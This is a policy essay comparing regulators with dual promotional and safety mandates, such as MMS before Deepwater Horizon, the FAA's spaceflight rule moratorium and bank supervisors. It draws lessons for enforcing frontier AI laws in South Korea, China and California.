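From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, handled most federal decisions about offshore oil and gas. It sold leases, which gave companies the right to drill in a particular area, and collected royalties on what they produced. It also reviewed drilling plans, issued permits and inspected rigs.

The leases and royalties brought in billions of dollars a year. In the multitask model, collecting that money is the easily measured task, because an official's superiors could see the revenue but not the blowouts an inspector had prevented. A 1978 law also called for the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources, while requiring protection of people and the environment.

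On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well and caused an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Barack Obama appointed, traced the immediate causes of the spill to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found serious faults in the regulator.

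The commission found that MMS favoured development over safety because of demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits. MMS had no clear guidance on how to balance its goals, which encouraged "a tendency to defer to industry". The commission's co-chair Bob Graham said in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* that the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety".

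Over two decades, MMS's budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation fell or stayed flat while deepwater production grew rapidly. The number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of Gulf water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. MMS had about 60 inspectors for the whole Gulf when the rig exploded.

The agency's expertise fell behind the companies' technology. One speaker at a 2010 U.S. House hearing described the agency's difficulty recruiting qualified engineers and inspectors. The commission later recommended pay scales like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

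**Reliance on companies.** *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) reproduces the finding that MMS didn't require a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is properly sealed. The crew did one anyway but misread it, which contributed heavily to the blowout. Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps* reports that Mary Kendall, the Interior Department's acting inspector general, described heavy reliance on companies to report their operations and royalties accurately.

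At least some MMS officials wanted stricter rules but could not get them past people outside the agency, which complicates the story that MMS was interested only in revenue. Under several administrations, MMS tried to make companies adopt a documented safety management system, but it gave in to industry opposition until after the disaster. It also proposed collecting more data on offshore incidents, a plan that failed when the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost.

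Besides blaming MMS, the commission therefore held the industry, members of Congress and successive administrations responsible for resisting stronger oversight or failing to support it. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* likewise describes a long shift in politics and public opinion towards production before the spill.

An independent inspector might not have prevented the blowout either. The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo, at least seven of which saved time. Each had a less risky alternative. The list records MMS approval for only one of the nine. Companies made the others on shore or on the rig, some only hours before the explosion. Separating inspectors from revenue collectors would therefore have helped only if the rules had also required companies to submit those decisions for review.

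### The offshore split and the 2026 merger

The Interior Department began to break up MMS within weeks. It moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled inspections.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) compares this reform with three earlier ones. In the 1970s, the United States took mine safety regulation away from the Interior Department and split the Atomic Energy Commission. Britain moved offshore safety out of its energy department after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

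The commission wanted a stronger separation than the department chose. It recommended a safety agency that would be independent, though housed in the Interior Department, with its own statute, a director serving a fixed term of five or six years, and funding from industry fees. In early 2011 one senior official oversaw all the offshore divisions, and Graham and his co-chair, William Reilly, argued that they were not separate enough.

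Congress never created the independent agency, so the split rested on an order from the interior secretary. On 10 July 2026 a later secretary, Doug Burgum, reversed most of it with another order. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged the leasing and safety bureaus into one agency with immediate effect, although it gave the new director up to nine months to settle the structure. Revenue collection remains separate.

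The department's argument has some merit. It kept revenue separate because that was the clearest conflict of interest, and it left the safety rules adopted since 2010 in force. The two bureaus also had duplicate management and computer systems. The department blames the disaster mainly on the companies' operational failures, which fits the commission's account of the immediate causes. But the department omits the commission's conclusion that the regulator's structure needed fundamental reform.

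It also links the merger to the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, so the official who oversees inspections now also has a production goal. The order does require clear internal lines of authority for safety enforcement and a report on the inspection programme within a year. The department says it carries out more than 12,000 inspections a year on nearly 1,300 structures. A sharp drop in that number after the merger would be a warning sign. A steady number would be weaker evidence of good regulation, since inspectors can keep up their count by making shorter visits. The National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) notes that the law requires an annual inspection of every facility, which limits how far a new director could cut back.

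The department had announced the plan in April (Bloomberg Government, *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul*, 2026). Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Environmentalists have raised similar objections (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). It is too early to see any effect on safety.

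### A ban on most passenger-safety rules in spaceflight

In commercial spaceflight, the law still requires the FAA both to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" launches and to protect the public. Companies need an FAA licence to launch or land a spacecraft. But since 2004 Congress has barred the agency from proposing most rules to protect the people on board. Supporters call this ban a "learning period" because it is supposed to let companies try different designs before the government sets standards.

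Spaceflight companies must warn passengers in writing about the risks and tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers waive claims against the company and the government. The FAA can set basic training and medical requirements and regulate the crew, since an incapacitated pilot could endanger people on the ground. It can also restrict a particular design or practice after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss.

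The ban was supposed to last eight years. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), written for Congress, records the extensions:

| Year of the extension | New end date |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| 2023 | 1 January 2024, then 9 March 2024 |
| 2024 | 11 May 2024, then 1 January 2025, then 1 January 2028 |

The ban will have lasted about 23 years if Congress does not extend it again. SpaceNews reported that the defence bill containing the latest extension also prolonged a scheme under which the government pays some large damage claims from launches. The scheme resembles the insurance scheme that Congress created for nuclear power in 1957, but launch companies, unlike nuclear companies, did not have to accept stricter safety procedures in return.

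The FAA wanted the ban to end, and in 2023 it told Congress that the United States was "ready for the sunset of the moratorium". The spaceflight companies on its advisory committee unanimously disagreed, and Congress sided with them. The FAA's position counts against the idea that an agency that promotes an industry always prefers weak rules. Like South Korea's science ministry, the FAA may have wanted more authority as well as a bigger industry.

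The companies had a reasonable argument. A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before engineers had found safer ones. With so few flights and such different vehicles, nobody knows which rules would work. GAO counted only 12 US commercial operations with people on board in 2023, up from four in 2018.

But the ban was also meant to give companies time to develop voluntary standards, and progress has been slow. The research organisation RAND found no evidence that the ban had helped companies develop these standards, and recommended letting it expire. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) reports that a later committee of industry representatives and experts saw no urgent need for a new safety framework. The committee blamed the slow progress on the industry's minimal growth.

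There is also no agreement on how to tell when the industry is ready. The FAA has published indicators of readiness but admits that they have no specific, measurable metrics. Its former advisory committee suggested waiting until flights were routine, which it thought could take decades. Companies can therefore always argue for another extension.

Nobody has shown that the ban has caused a death. Only one US commercial spaceflight with people on board has ended in a fatal accident, a Virgin Galactic test flight in 2014 that killed one of its pilots. The FAA could have written new rules in response but did not, and NTSB investigators did not recommend any.

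Members of Congress disagree about whether the FAA should both promote commercial spaceflight and regulate its safety. In 2021 Representative Brian Babin argued that the tension between the two roles produces a balanced relationship with industry, while Representative Peter DeFazio pointed out that the FAA no longer had a duty to promote aviation. GAO warned of a potential conflict of interest. The FAA's parent, the U.S. Department of Transportation, still openly promotes the industry. Its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* presents faster licensing as a way to "supercharge American space dominance".

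### Comparing the four possible causes

The table separates the two aviation failures, because the FAA's mandate had changed between them.

| Case | Promotional mandate | Money | Expertise | Reliance on the firm's own checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuJet, 1996 | Explicit, but its effect is hard to separate from ordinary cost-benefit analysis | FAA rejected fire protection because of its cost to airlines | FAA staff had recognised problems at the airline | Airline failed to supervise its contractor |
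| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Mostly removed, though Congress still pressed for faster approval | FAA could not afford to do all the checking itself | Boeing understood MCAS better than the FAA did | Very high, through delegated certification |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Strong, with revenue as an additional motive | Budget did not keep up with deepwater drilling | Too few qualified engineers and inspectors | High, with few rules on important tests |
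| Crewed spaceflight since 2004 | Explicit, and Congress also bars most rules | Companies question whether the FAA has enough resources | FAA has trouble hiring | Almost complete for passenger safety |

Reliance on companies is the most consistent feature of these cases, but regulators also relied on them in the decades when flying became safer. This reliance seems most dangerous when the regulator can't tell a good check from a bad one, so money and expertise are important even if the agency has no promotional role. The offshore case is the best evidence against combining promotion with safety regulation, because the commission found that pressure for revenue and faster permits had affected MMS's priorities. Even there, people outside the agency blocked rules it had proposed.

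### What carries over to frontier AI

**Dependence on the developer** applies almost fully to AI. A frontier developer runs its own tests and usually understands its model better than any official does, as Boeing did with MCAS. Illinois avoids one fault of the FAA's system by requiring independent auditors. But those auditors will mostly check the developer against its own standards, whereas Boeing's engineers at least had to apply the FAA's.

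The biggest difference from aviation is that frontier AI lacks **mature standards**. Under the usual interpretation of the FAA's rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that figure from tests of parts and from millions of earlier flights, although a bad assumption about pilots undermined the calculation for the 737 MAX. Nobody has an equivalent method for estimating how often a frontier model will help someone build a weapon. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues compare possible licences for frontier AI with those in air travel, power generation and banking. They argue that experts must develop safety standards for the most capable models before a licence could be based on them.

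**Frequent accidents** to learn from are also missing in commercial spaceflight and frontier AI. US airlines operate roughly ten million scheduled flights a year. The Congressional Research Service puts their 2023 accident rate at less than 0.15 per 100,000 flights, which gives investigators up to about 15 accidents a year to study, most of them without deaths. For suborbital spaceflight, the Service counts one catastrophic failure in 36 launches, or 2.8%. With so few launches, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 7. The risk from frontier AI is even harder to estimate, because there is no agreed equivalent of a flight and the catastrophes in question have not happened.

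Near misses could partly fill this gap. The Gulf of Mexico had 79 reported losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, which gave regulators far more to learn from than the rare disasters did. The offshore commission recommended detailed public reporting of near misses. To build a similar record, an AI regulator would need a broader definition of an incident than California's, which mostly covers events that have already caused harm.

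Licensing gives a regulator much more power than small fines do. The FAA kept the Boeing 737 MAX out of service for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The maximum penalties for frontier AI developers in California and South Korea are tiny by comparison, even for defying a Korean suspension order. The aviation record is therefore weak evidence of whether AI duties backed by such penalties will work. It is better evidence of what an agency that promotes an industry can achieve when no product may enter service without its approval.

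Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), based on interviews about AI in aviation, is more hopeful. It found little evidence that competition was making companies cut back on safety, partly because extensive regulation slowed the use of AI in the most critical systems. That finding applies to AI inside aircraft, where existing rules already protect passengers. Companies that release general-purpose models face no comparable approval process.

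The spaceflight example calls for caution mainly because of consent. Space tourists choose to fly and sign a form about the risks. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be more like people living under the flight path, whom the spaceflight law, though strongly promotional, has always protected through launch licences. A moratorium on duties to prevent catastrophic AI risk would therefore go further than the spaceflight ban.

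The ban's history is more relevant to grace periods in AI law. South Korea's grace period has a minimum length but no measurable test of when companies are ready. Spaceflight companies have repeatedly won extensions under a similar arrangement. A legislature could reduce the risk of repeated extensions by writing the detailed rules in advance and making the duties start automatically on a fixed date. The FAA will have no such rules when the ban ends in 2028, and it expects to begin developing them only then.

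## Studies comparing many regulators and many enforcement policies

Most people know about the nuclear and offshore oil regulators because of accidents. Larger datasets also include agencies that never made the news, so they can show whether regulators with several jobs do worse on average. Other studies test what happens when regulators are lenient with firms.

### American agencies with one purpose or several

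The broadest comparison is Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a doctoral dissertation that became a book in 2017. It covers 144 US federal agencies and 1,062 of their programmes. An agency counts as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as research, loans or grants.

The scores come from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office used from 2002 to 2008 to grade nearly every federal programme. Carrigan used only the portion of the grade that measured whether a programme achieved its goals, scored from 0 to 100, and gave larger programmes more weight. The table also includes a staff survey from 2006 and 2008.

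| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other purposes | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

After adjusting for funding and political leanings, the multiple-purpose regulators scored about 9.5 points lower than all the other agencies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small. It was the same size when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department. (Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, a review of the book, says multiple-purpose regulators scored 32% lower than pure regulators. The averages above give 24%. The pure regulators scored 32% *higher*.)

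The multiple-purpose regulators did about equally badly at both jobs, averaging 49.0 for their regulatory programmes and 48.2 for the rest. This fits the theory of fuzzy missions better than it fits the ten-hour example. But the staff survey supports that theory only weakly, because adjusting for how well employees understood their agency's goals shrank the gap by just 14% and made almost no difference within departments.

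The main weakness for our purposes is that an agency's second job often has nothing to do with promoting the industry it regulates. An agency that regulates pesticides and also gives grants for cleaning up lakes would count as multiple-purpose. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) addresses the conflict more directly, and finds that agencies with more programmes struggle largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same target. A ministry that both funds and polices AI developers has to do this.

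The graders may also have been biased. They worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored higher. A difference in reputation about as large as that between the labour and interior departments was associated with an 11-point difference in score, more than the gap between the types of agency. Carrigan adjusted for this, but I am still less willing to treat the scores as a pure measure of performance.

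### A good grade before the oil spill

PART also graded the Minerals Management Service (MMS) five years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The budget office's 2005 review, *Detailed Information on the Minerals Management Service*, rated its offshore regulation "Effective" and gave it 78% for results, well above the average for agencies that only regulate. MMS scored lower for its leasing programme, which received 67% in a review a year earlier.

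The reviewers noted that no platform had spilled more than 1,000 barrels since 1982. They also cited how rarely MMS's decisions were challenged. Between 1999 and 2003, the agency faced one challenge to its 1,997 approvals of exploration plans and none to its 2,850 drilling permits. An agency that gave companies whatever they asked for could also have faced few challenges, as long as nobody else objected.

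MMS based its target for worker deaths on a five-year average, and from 2005 it left out the worst year so that one "outlier" accident would not distort the average. This made the target stricter, but it also treated a disaster as a statistical anomaly. The review of the regulatory programme also measured the amount of oil and gas recovered per dollar of funding, so a high score could partly reflect production.

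PART scores may still be useful for routine work, but a safety regulator could get a high score without being prepared for a catastrophe.

### Carrigan's case against the simple explanation

After the spill, the usual explanation was that MMS had gone easy on companies because it collected money from them. Carrigan accepts that combining purposes has costs but doubts this account, for several reasons:

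- The revenue collectors and the offshore regulators barely worked together. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and 0.4% in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineers and investigators were in Louisiana.
- Congress let MMS keep some rental income, but the rent came from leases that were not yet producing, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. Approving a well quickly did not bring the regulators more money.
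- Until 2010 most of the criticism from Congress and auditors concerned revenue collection. Offshore staff even failed to pass on production data that the revenue auditors needed. If MMS had sacrificed regulation to revenue, one would expect the revenue side to be the healthy one.

I find this persuasive for revenue but less so for leasing, because the same division sold leases and regulated drilling. Two agencies had shared those jobs until officials combined them in 1982 to address what a congressional committee called "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Carrigan writes elsewhere that, before the 2010 spill, some reformers wanted to combine even more of the government's minerals work.

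Carrigan concedes that the combined division created the conditions for a conflict, but argues that politics decided which side won. In MMS's first 13 years, its officials testified at 21 congressional hearings that included substantial discussion of offshore regulation, but in the next 15 years they testified at only one. From 1996 to 2009 the regulatory budget grew by 2.3% a year and the leasing budget by 3.7%. A 2006 law ordered MMS to offer 8.3 million acres for leasing within a year. Public opinion also shifted, from favoring environmental protection over economic growth by almost four to one in 1991 to slightly favoring growth by early 2010.

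On this view, a single-purpose regulator would have faced the same pressure and might have behaved much the same way. I think that goes a little too far, because a separate safety agency would not have received the order to lease 8.3 million acres, and its inspectors' managers would not have had to meet the deadline. Carrigan does allow that separation might help if it shields officials from such pressure.

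### Two supervisors for the same bank

Banking offers a cleaner comparison. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule set by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of supervisor rated the same bank. Their sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

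The later version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The banks and the rules were the same, so the difference must come mostly from the supervisors. Strictness is not always right, but banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors, and a bank whose state supervisor was especially lenient was more likely to get into severe trouble later.

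The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 2012 version gave some weight to regulatory capture as an explanation. In a 2013 version, Agarwal and colleagues instead attributed the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as a cause, including the "revolving door" through which officials take jobs in the industry.

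This is the best evidence I know of that concern for local business can weaken enforcement even when the written rules stay the same. It suggests that officials may be lenient without a legal duty to promote an industry, though it doesn't test the effect of such a duty. If the result applies to AI, officials in a Shenzhen district who want to keep its AI companies would enforce a national safety rule less strictly than the national regulator would.

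*Should Banking Supervision and Monetary Policy Tasks be Given to Different Agencies?* compares countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Inflation was considerably higher and more volatile where the central bank was the only bank supervisor. This suggests that supervising banks may distract a central bank from controlling prices, or tempt it to keep weak banks alive with cheap money. But there are few such countries, and they differ from the others in many other ways. Inflation also doesn't measure how well the central banks supervised.

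### The selection problem

Legislatures do not assign jobs to agencies at random. They may combine promotion and regulation in industries that are already hard to regulate, perhaps because the technology is new or because the tasks overlap, as leasing and drilling did. Agencies with both jobs would then do worse than others even if combining the jobs did no harm.

A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an agency in a hard industry scores 45 and an agency in an easy one scores 60, however the legislature organises them. If 80% of the combined agencies and 20% of the others are in hard industries, the combined agencies will average 48 and the others 57. This nine-point gap is almost exactly the one in the PART data, even though the agencies' structure has no effect on their scores in this example.

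Carrigan notes that politicians may reorganise an agency because it performs poorly. If they split up the worst combined agencies, the better ones would remain in the data, and the true performance gap between combined and other agencies would be larger than the measured one. This is a reasonable point, but it does not address the possibility that combined agencies regulate harder industries. Comparing agencies within one department only partly helps, because a department can contain both hard and easy jobs. Carrigan also suggests that the complexity of the work may explain some of the poor results.

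An agency's formal structure may not describe how it works in practice either. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole 2015), a review of this research, notes that employees' backgrounds, the distance between offices and shared procedures can reinforce or undo the structure the legislature set up. Two agencies with the same mandate may therefore separate their functions to very different degrees.

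Enforcement studies face a similar problem because supervisors watch troubled banks more closely, so a naive comparison would suggest that strict supervision causes banks to fail. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) avoids this by using the rotation between state and federal examiners, which made it nearly random whether a bank had a strict examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis. The same method can't be used for frontier AI developers, because none of them alternates between a regulator that promotes the industry and one that does not.

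### Fines, warnings and fewer inspections

A promotional law can also weaken enforcement directly, by replacing fines with warnings or excusing first offences. Most research on such policies concerns environmental regulation. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews this research and finds that inspections and penalties reduce later violations, both at the plant concerned and at other plants whose operators hear about the case. It also finds significant reductions in emissions, so the improvement is not limited to paperwork. A later review, *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Shimshack, 2014), describes environmental laws without monitoring and enforcement as "largely nonbinding guidance".

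**Warnings in place of fines.** Shimshack and Michael Ward studied large American paper mills and found that an additional fine cut violations among mills in the same state by about two-thirds the following year. Most of the drop came from mills other than the one fined, which had learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

Research on workplace safety has produced similar findings. Amelia Haviland and colleagues found that injuries at Pennsylvania factories fell by roughly a fifth a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but found no such fall after inspections without a penalty. Selection could explain part of the difference, because inspectors fine the factories that have more to fix.

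**Leniency for first offences** is easier to defend. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer modelled US air pollution enforcement, which treats repeat offenders much more harshly than others. They estimated that charging every offender the same fine, with total fines unchanged, would raise the damage from pollution by 164%. The figure depends on their model, but it makes sense that a mild first response works when firms expect a much harsher second one. Shanghai's no-penalty list could work this way if serious penalties followed for repeat offenders. A general pause such as South Korea's grace period postpones both responses for most breaches.

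The number of inspections may matter less than where inspectors go. In California, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that random safety inspections cut injury rates by 9.4%. In Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with a regulator to double inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance with pollution rules rose only slightly. The inspectors had already been targeting the worst polluters, and the extra visits mostly went to plants that polluted less. Excusing minor breaches could therefore do little harm if it left inspectors more time for dangerous ones.

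Fines are also only part of what enforcement costs a company. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, US environmental cases in 2011 led to $168 million in fines and required companies to spend about $19 billion on pollution control, more than 100 times as much. A regulator with small fines can still be effective if companies have to obey its orders, but South Korea's act does little to ensure this.

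In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a review that also covers tax and safety rules, Shimshack concludes that deterrence has limits and that regulators also need other tools. Some firms comply to protect their reputation or because of their managers' values, and a frontier AI developer might too.

### Applying averages to a handful of developers

These studies can shift our starting expectations about a new AI regulator, but they are a poor guide to how any one agency will perform. The PART scores vary so widely within each group that, if they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen multiple-purpose regulator would outscore a randomly chosen other agency about 37% of the time. South Korea's science ministry could easily be one of the better multiple-purpose regulators. We also can't use the scores to estimate how much a dual mandate changes the chance of a catastrophe, because no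 one knows how a nine-point gap translates into accidents.

The results on fines are a better guide to the direction of the effect on AI developers than to its size. Paper mill operators learn from what happens at dozens of other mills, while SB 53 covers only a few companies. Those companies would certainly notice a fine against a competitor, so one case might have a strong effect. But the mills faced fines that were worth avoiding, and California's maximum fine is trivial for the largest developers. In the Pennsylvania study, penalties had no detectable effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, and the leading AI developers are far larger.

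Enforcement is easier in some ways when there are few firms. An agency that oversees eight developers can examine each one every year, so it has less need to choose targets carefully or rely on firms' fear of a random inspection. It is more likely to have trouble understanding what it finds.

An agency that oversees only a few AI developers would also struggle to learn from its own record. Suppose that each of eight developers has a 30% chance of breaking an important rule in a given year, independently of the others. All eight would comply in about one year out of 17. After such a year, the agency might think its gentle approach was working, and it could take several more years to discover otherwise. An environmental regulator with thousands of plants would notice a 30% violation rate almost immediately.

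## Enforcement so far in South Korea and China

South Korea's AI act has been in force since 22 January 2026, but the science ministry chose to spend the first year advising companies rather than policing them. In China, the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations are four years old, but most visible enforcement against AI services comes from the national cyberspace regulator and its local offices.

### What the Korean grace period suspends

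Accounts of South Korea's grace period differ. Cooley describes a year without fines, which would still let the ministry investigate companies and order corrections. Shin & Kim describe a pause of at least a year that also covers investigations and corrective orders.

The ministry's statements support the broader version. Its deputy minister for AI policy, Kim Kyeong-man, briefed reporters two days before the act took effect. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government planned no investigations or administrative sanctions during the period. Shin & Kim, citing two ministry press releases, add that the ministry will still investigate in "very exceptional cases", such as a death or a human rights violation. Digital Today describes the same exception. The narrower version probably comes from the ministry's announcement of the draft decree, which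 was about fines.

The difference matters because, for most of the safety duties, a fine comes only after an investigation and a corrective order. Under a pause on fines alone, the ministry could still have demanded a frontier developer's risk assessment and ordered the developer to fix any gaps. The actual pause stops investigations, so in ordinary cases the ministry will not find out whether an assessment exists.

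The exception doesn't help much with catastrophic risk, since it depends on serious harm or a violation of rights. If a developer skipped its risk assessment and released a dangerous model, the ministry would have no reason under this policy to investigate until something went badly wrong.

The grace period is a ministry policy and not part of the act. Companies' duties remain legally binding throughout, and the ministry could end the period early or extend it without asking parliament. In the United States, by contrast, Congress had to pass a law each time it extended the ban on passenger-safety rules for spaceflight.

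### The frontier duty may apply to nobody

Jie also reports that, in January 2026, the government believed no AI model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria for the frontier safety duty in Article 32, and no domestic service counted as high-impact AI. By the government's account, then, only the transparency rules, one of the three regulated areas, applied to anyone when the law took effect.

The claim about frontier models is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which put two American models well above 10^26 operations in 2025. The government may have doubted those estimates or decided that the models failed one of the two vaguer conditions, on cutting-edge technology and widespread impact. Either way, the ministry has not investigated whether its belief is correct, and a developer that agrees with the ministry has no reason to submit anything.

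Article 32 does worse on the six-question test than its text suggests, because the government read it as applying to no existing developer. That reading may have changed since January, as developers have released much stronger models. Naming even one model that meets the conditions would strengthen Article 32 more than a larger fine would.

### How the ministry arrived at the pause

Companies started asking for leniency soon after parliament passed the act. In February 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported a call at a parliamentary hearing for a grace period of two to three years. Start-ups were particularly worried about the ministry's power to investigate, because a single investigation could cripple them. By April the government was considering adding exceptions to that power by decree, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding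 Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

In June 2025, the ministry told the new president's planning team in a report that it might suspend the fines for some time, and might draft the decree and rules so that the law would "heavily prioritize AI development". It added that suspending the fines would have much the same effect as delaying the provision that imposes them. Yoo (2025) reviewed a copy of the report for *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*.

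This is direct evidence, from before the law had ever been enforced, that promotion influenced enforcement policy. It also makes the failure of the bill for a three-year delay less reassuring, because the ministry had already worked out that it could get a similar result without a bill.

The ministry promised a one-year pause, not the three years the companies wanted. It could also argue that it still had to write a decree and several guidelines for the new law, and that fining companies before they could read the guidelines would have been unfair. That argument is fairly good for small companies with labelling questions, but the largest developers can afford lawyers, and California gave them no comparable pause.

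### The support desk and the Safety Institute

The ministry offered companies advice instead of enforcing the act. Its support desk employs experts who helped draft the decree and guidelines, according to Digital Today. Companies can ask questions anonymously, and the desk keeps the answers confidential. The desk is based at the Korea AI and Software Industry Association, a trade body.

*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online requests by late September. That is about 13 a week. Of these requests, 212 (46%) concerned transparency and 117 (25%) concerned whether a system was high-impact. The published breakdown has no separate figure for frontier safety.

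Confidential advice probably encourages honest questions, and a company that asks how to label its videos is more likely to label them. But the desk's figures only cover the number of questions, so they don't show whether companies complied. Confidentiality also prevents other companies from learning from an answer unless the ministry turns it into a guideline.

The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research body and planned to have about 30 staff. Its research and model evaluations could be useful preparation, because a regulator that can't evaluate models will have trouble judging a developer's risk assessment. But if no model falls under Article 32, the institute has no compulsory submissions to practise on.

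The policy rules out corrective orders except in cases of serious harm. It is unclear whether the ministry has used that exception to investigate a company or issue an order.

### How ready Korean companies were

In late 2025, Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports start-ups, carried out the survey Lee cites, asking 101 AI start-ups how well they had prepared for the act. Only 2% had a real plan. Another 48.5% knew little about the act and had not prepared, and the same share knew about it but considered their preparation inadequate.

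The result is too lopsided for the small sample to matter much. A bigger problem is that the question did not separate companies with duties under the act from those without any. A start-up that makes warehouse software may have nothing to prepare for but would still count as unprepared. The sponsor also represents companies that stood to gain from a delay. The survey supports a period of advice for small companies, but it does not show whether OpenAI or xAI needed one.

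Ten months into the grace period, companies still had basic questions about who was covered. 김 reports an example that a lawyer gave at a November seminar. A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the act. Applicants might then never learn that an AI had assessed them. The lawyer said the act's wording allowed this reading, but did not claim that the reading was correct.

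Business groups have the opposite worry. In October the Korea Economic Association, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes to the act. 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, reports its complaint that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI offered to customers. If a lawyer fears that in-house AI escapes the law while the companies fear that it doesn't, the rules are probably unclear, whatever either side would gain from saying so. (The transparency duties do exempt AI that a provider uses only for its own internal business.)

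### Whether the pause will end in January 2027

The minimum one-year period ends on 22 January 2027, but the ministry never set a final date. Officials said at the January briefing that they might extend the period depending on how international standards and market conditions developed. Those criteria could justify an extension in almost any circumstances.

The ministry's timetable suggests a longer pause, at least for high-impact AI. The ministry is revising the guidelines on which systems count as high-impact, and aims to finish in January 2027 or by the end of June at the latest (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”*). Companies could reasonably object to fines under criteria that the ministry was about to replace. That objection is weaker for labels, which already have detailed guidelines, and the revision does not concern frontier models.

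Work on the promotional half moved faster. Shin & Kim report that the ministry published its draft decree on the new promotional provisions on 21 May, two months before they were due to take effect. The comparison slightly favours the promotional side, since a list of products for public buyers is easier to write than a definition of "significant impact". A law professor quoted by 조 thinks the definition should be in the act or a binding decree, because people will judge the impact differently depending on their point of view.

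Political pressure also favours leniency. In September 2026, leading American developers called for slower development of frontier AI, and *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'* (윤, 2026) pointed out that South Korea already had a safety duty for such models. According to Seoul Shinmun's headline, the Korean government's position was that there was no room to slow down. South Korea's AI budget for 2027 is 9.4 trillion won (roughly $6.5 billion), and *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (김, 2026) reports that industry and academics also want the government to create early demand for Korean products. Officials will have to show results for that money, but nobody has set them a comparable target for safety.

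Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised the first year's emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells AI services, so its praise is weak evidence that the approach protects anyone, though it may be right that unpredictable rules discourage investment.

### Looking for enforcement in Shenzhen and Shanghai

It is unclear whether Shenzhen or Shanghai has ever punished a company under its AI regulation. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the Shenzhen regulation refers to other laws for sanctions and the Shanghai one has no penalty clause. An official who punished a company for discriminating against users would probably cite consumer or data protection law, and the decision might not mention the AI regulation.

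A list of high-risk products has to be public to work properly, since companies need to know whether their products are on it. Companies also need to know which violations officials will excuse, so that list has to be public too. Neither list appears to have been published after four years, which is good evidence that neither city has put these provisions into effect.

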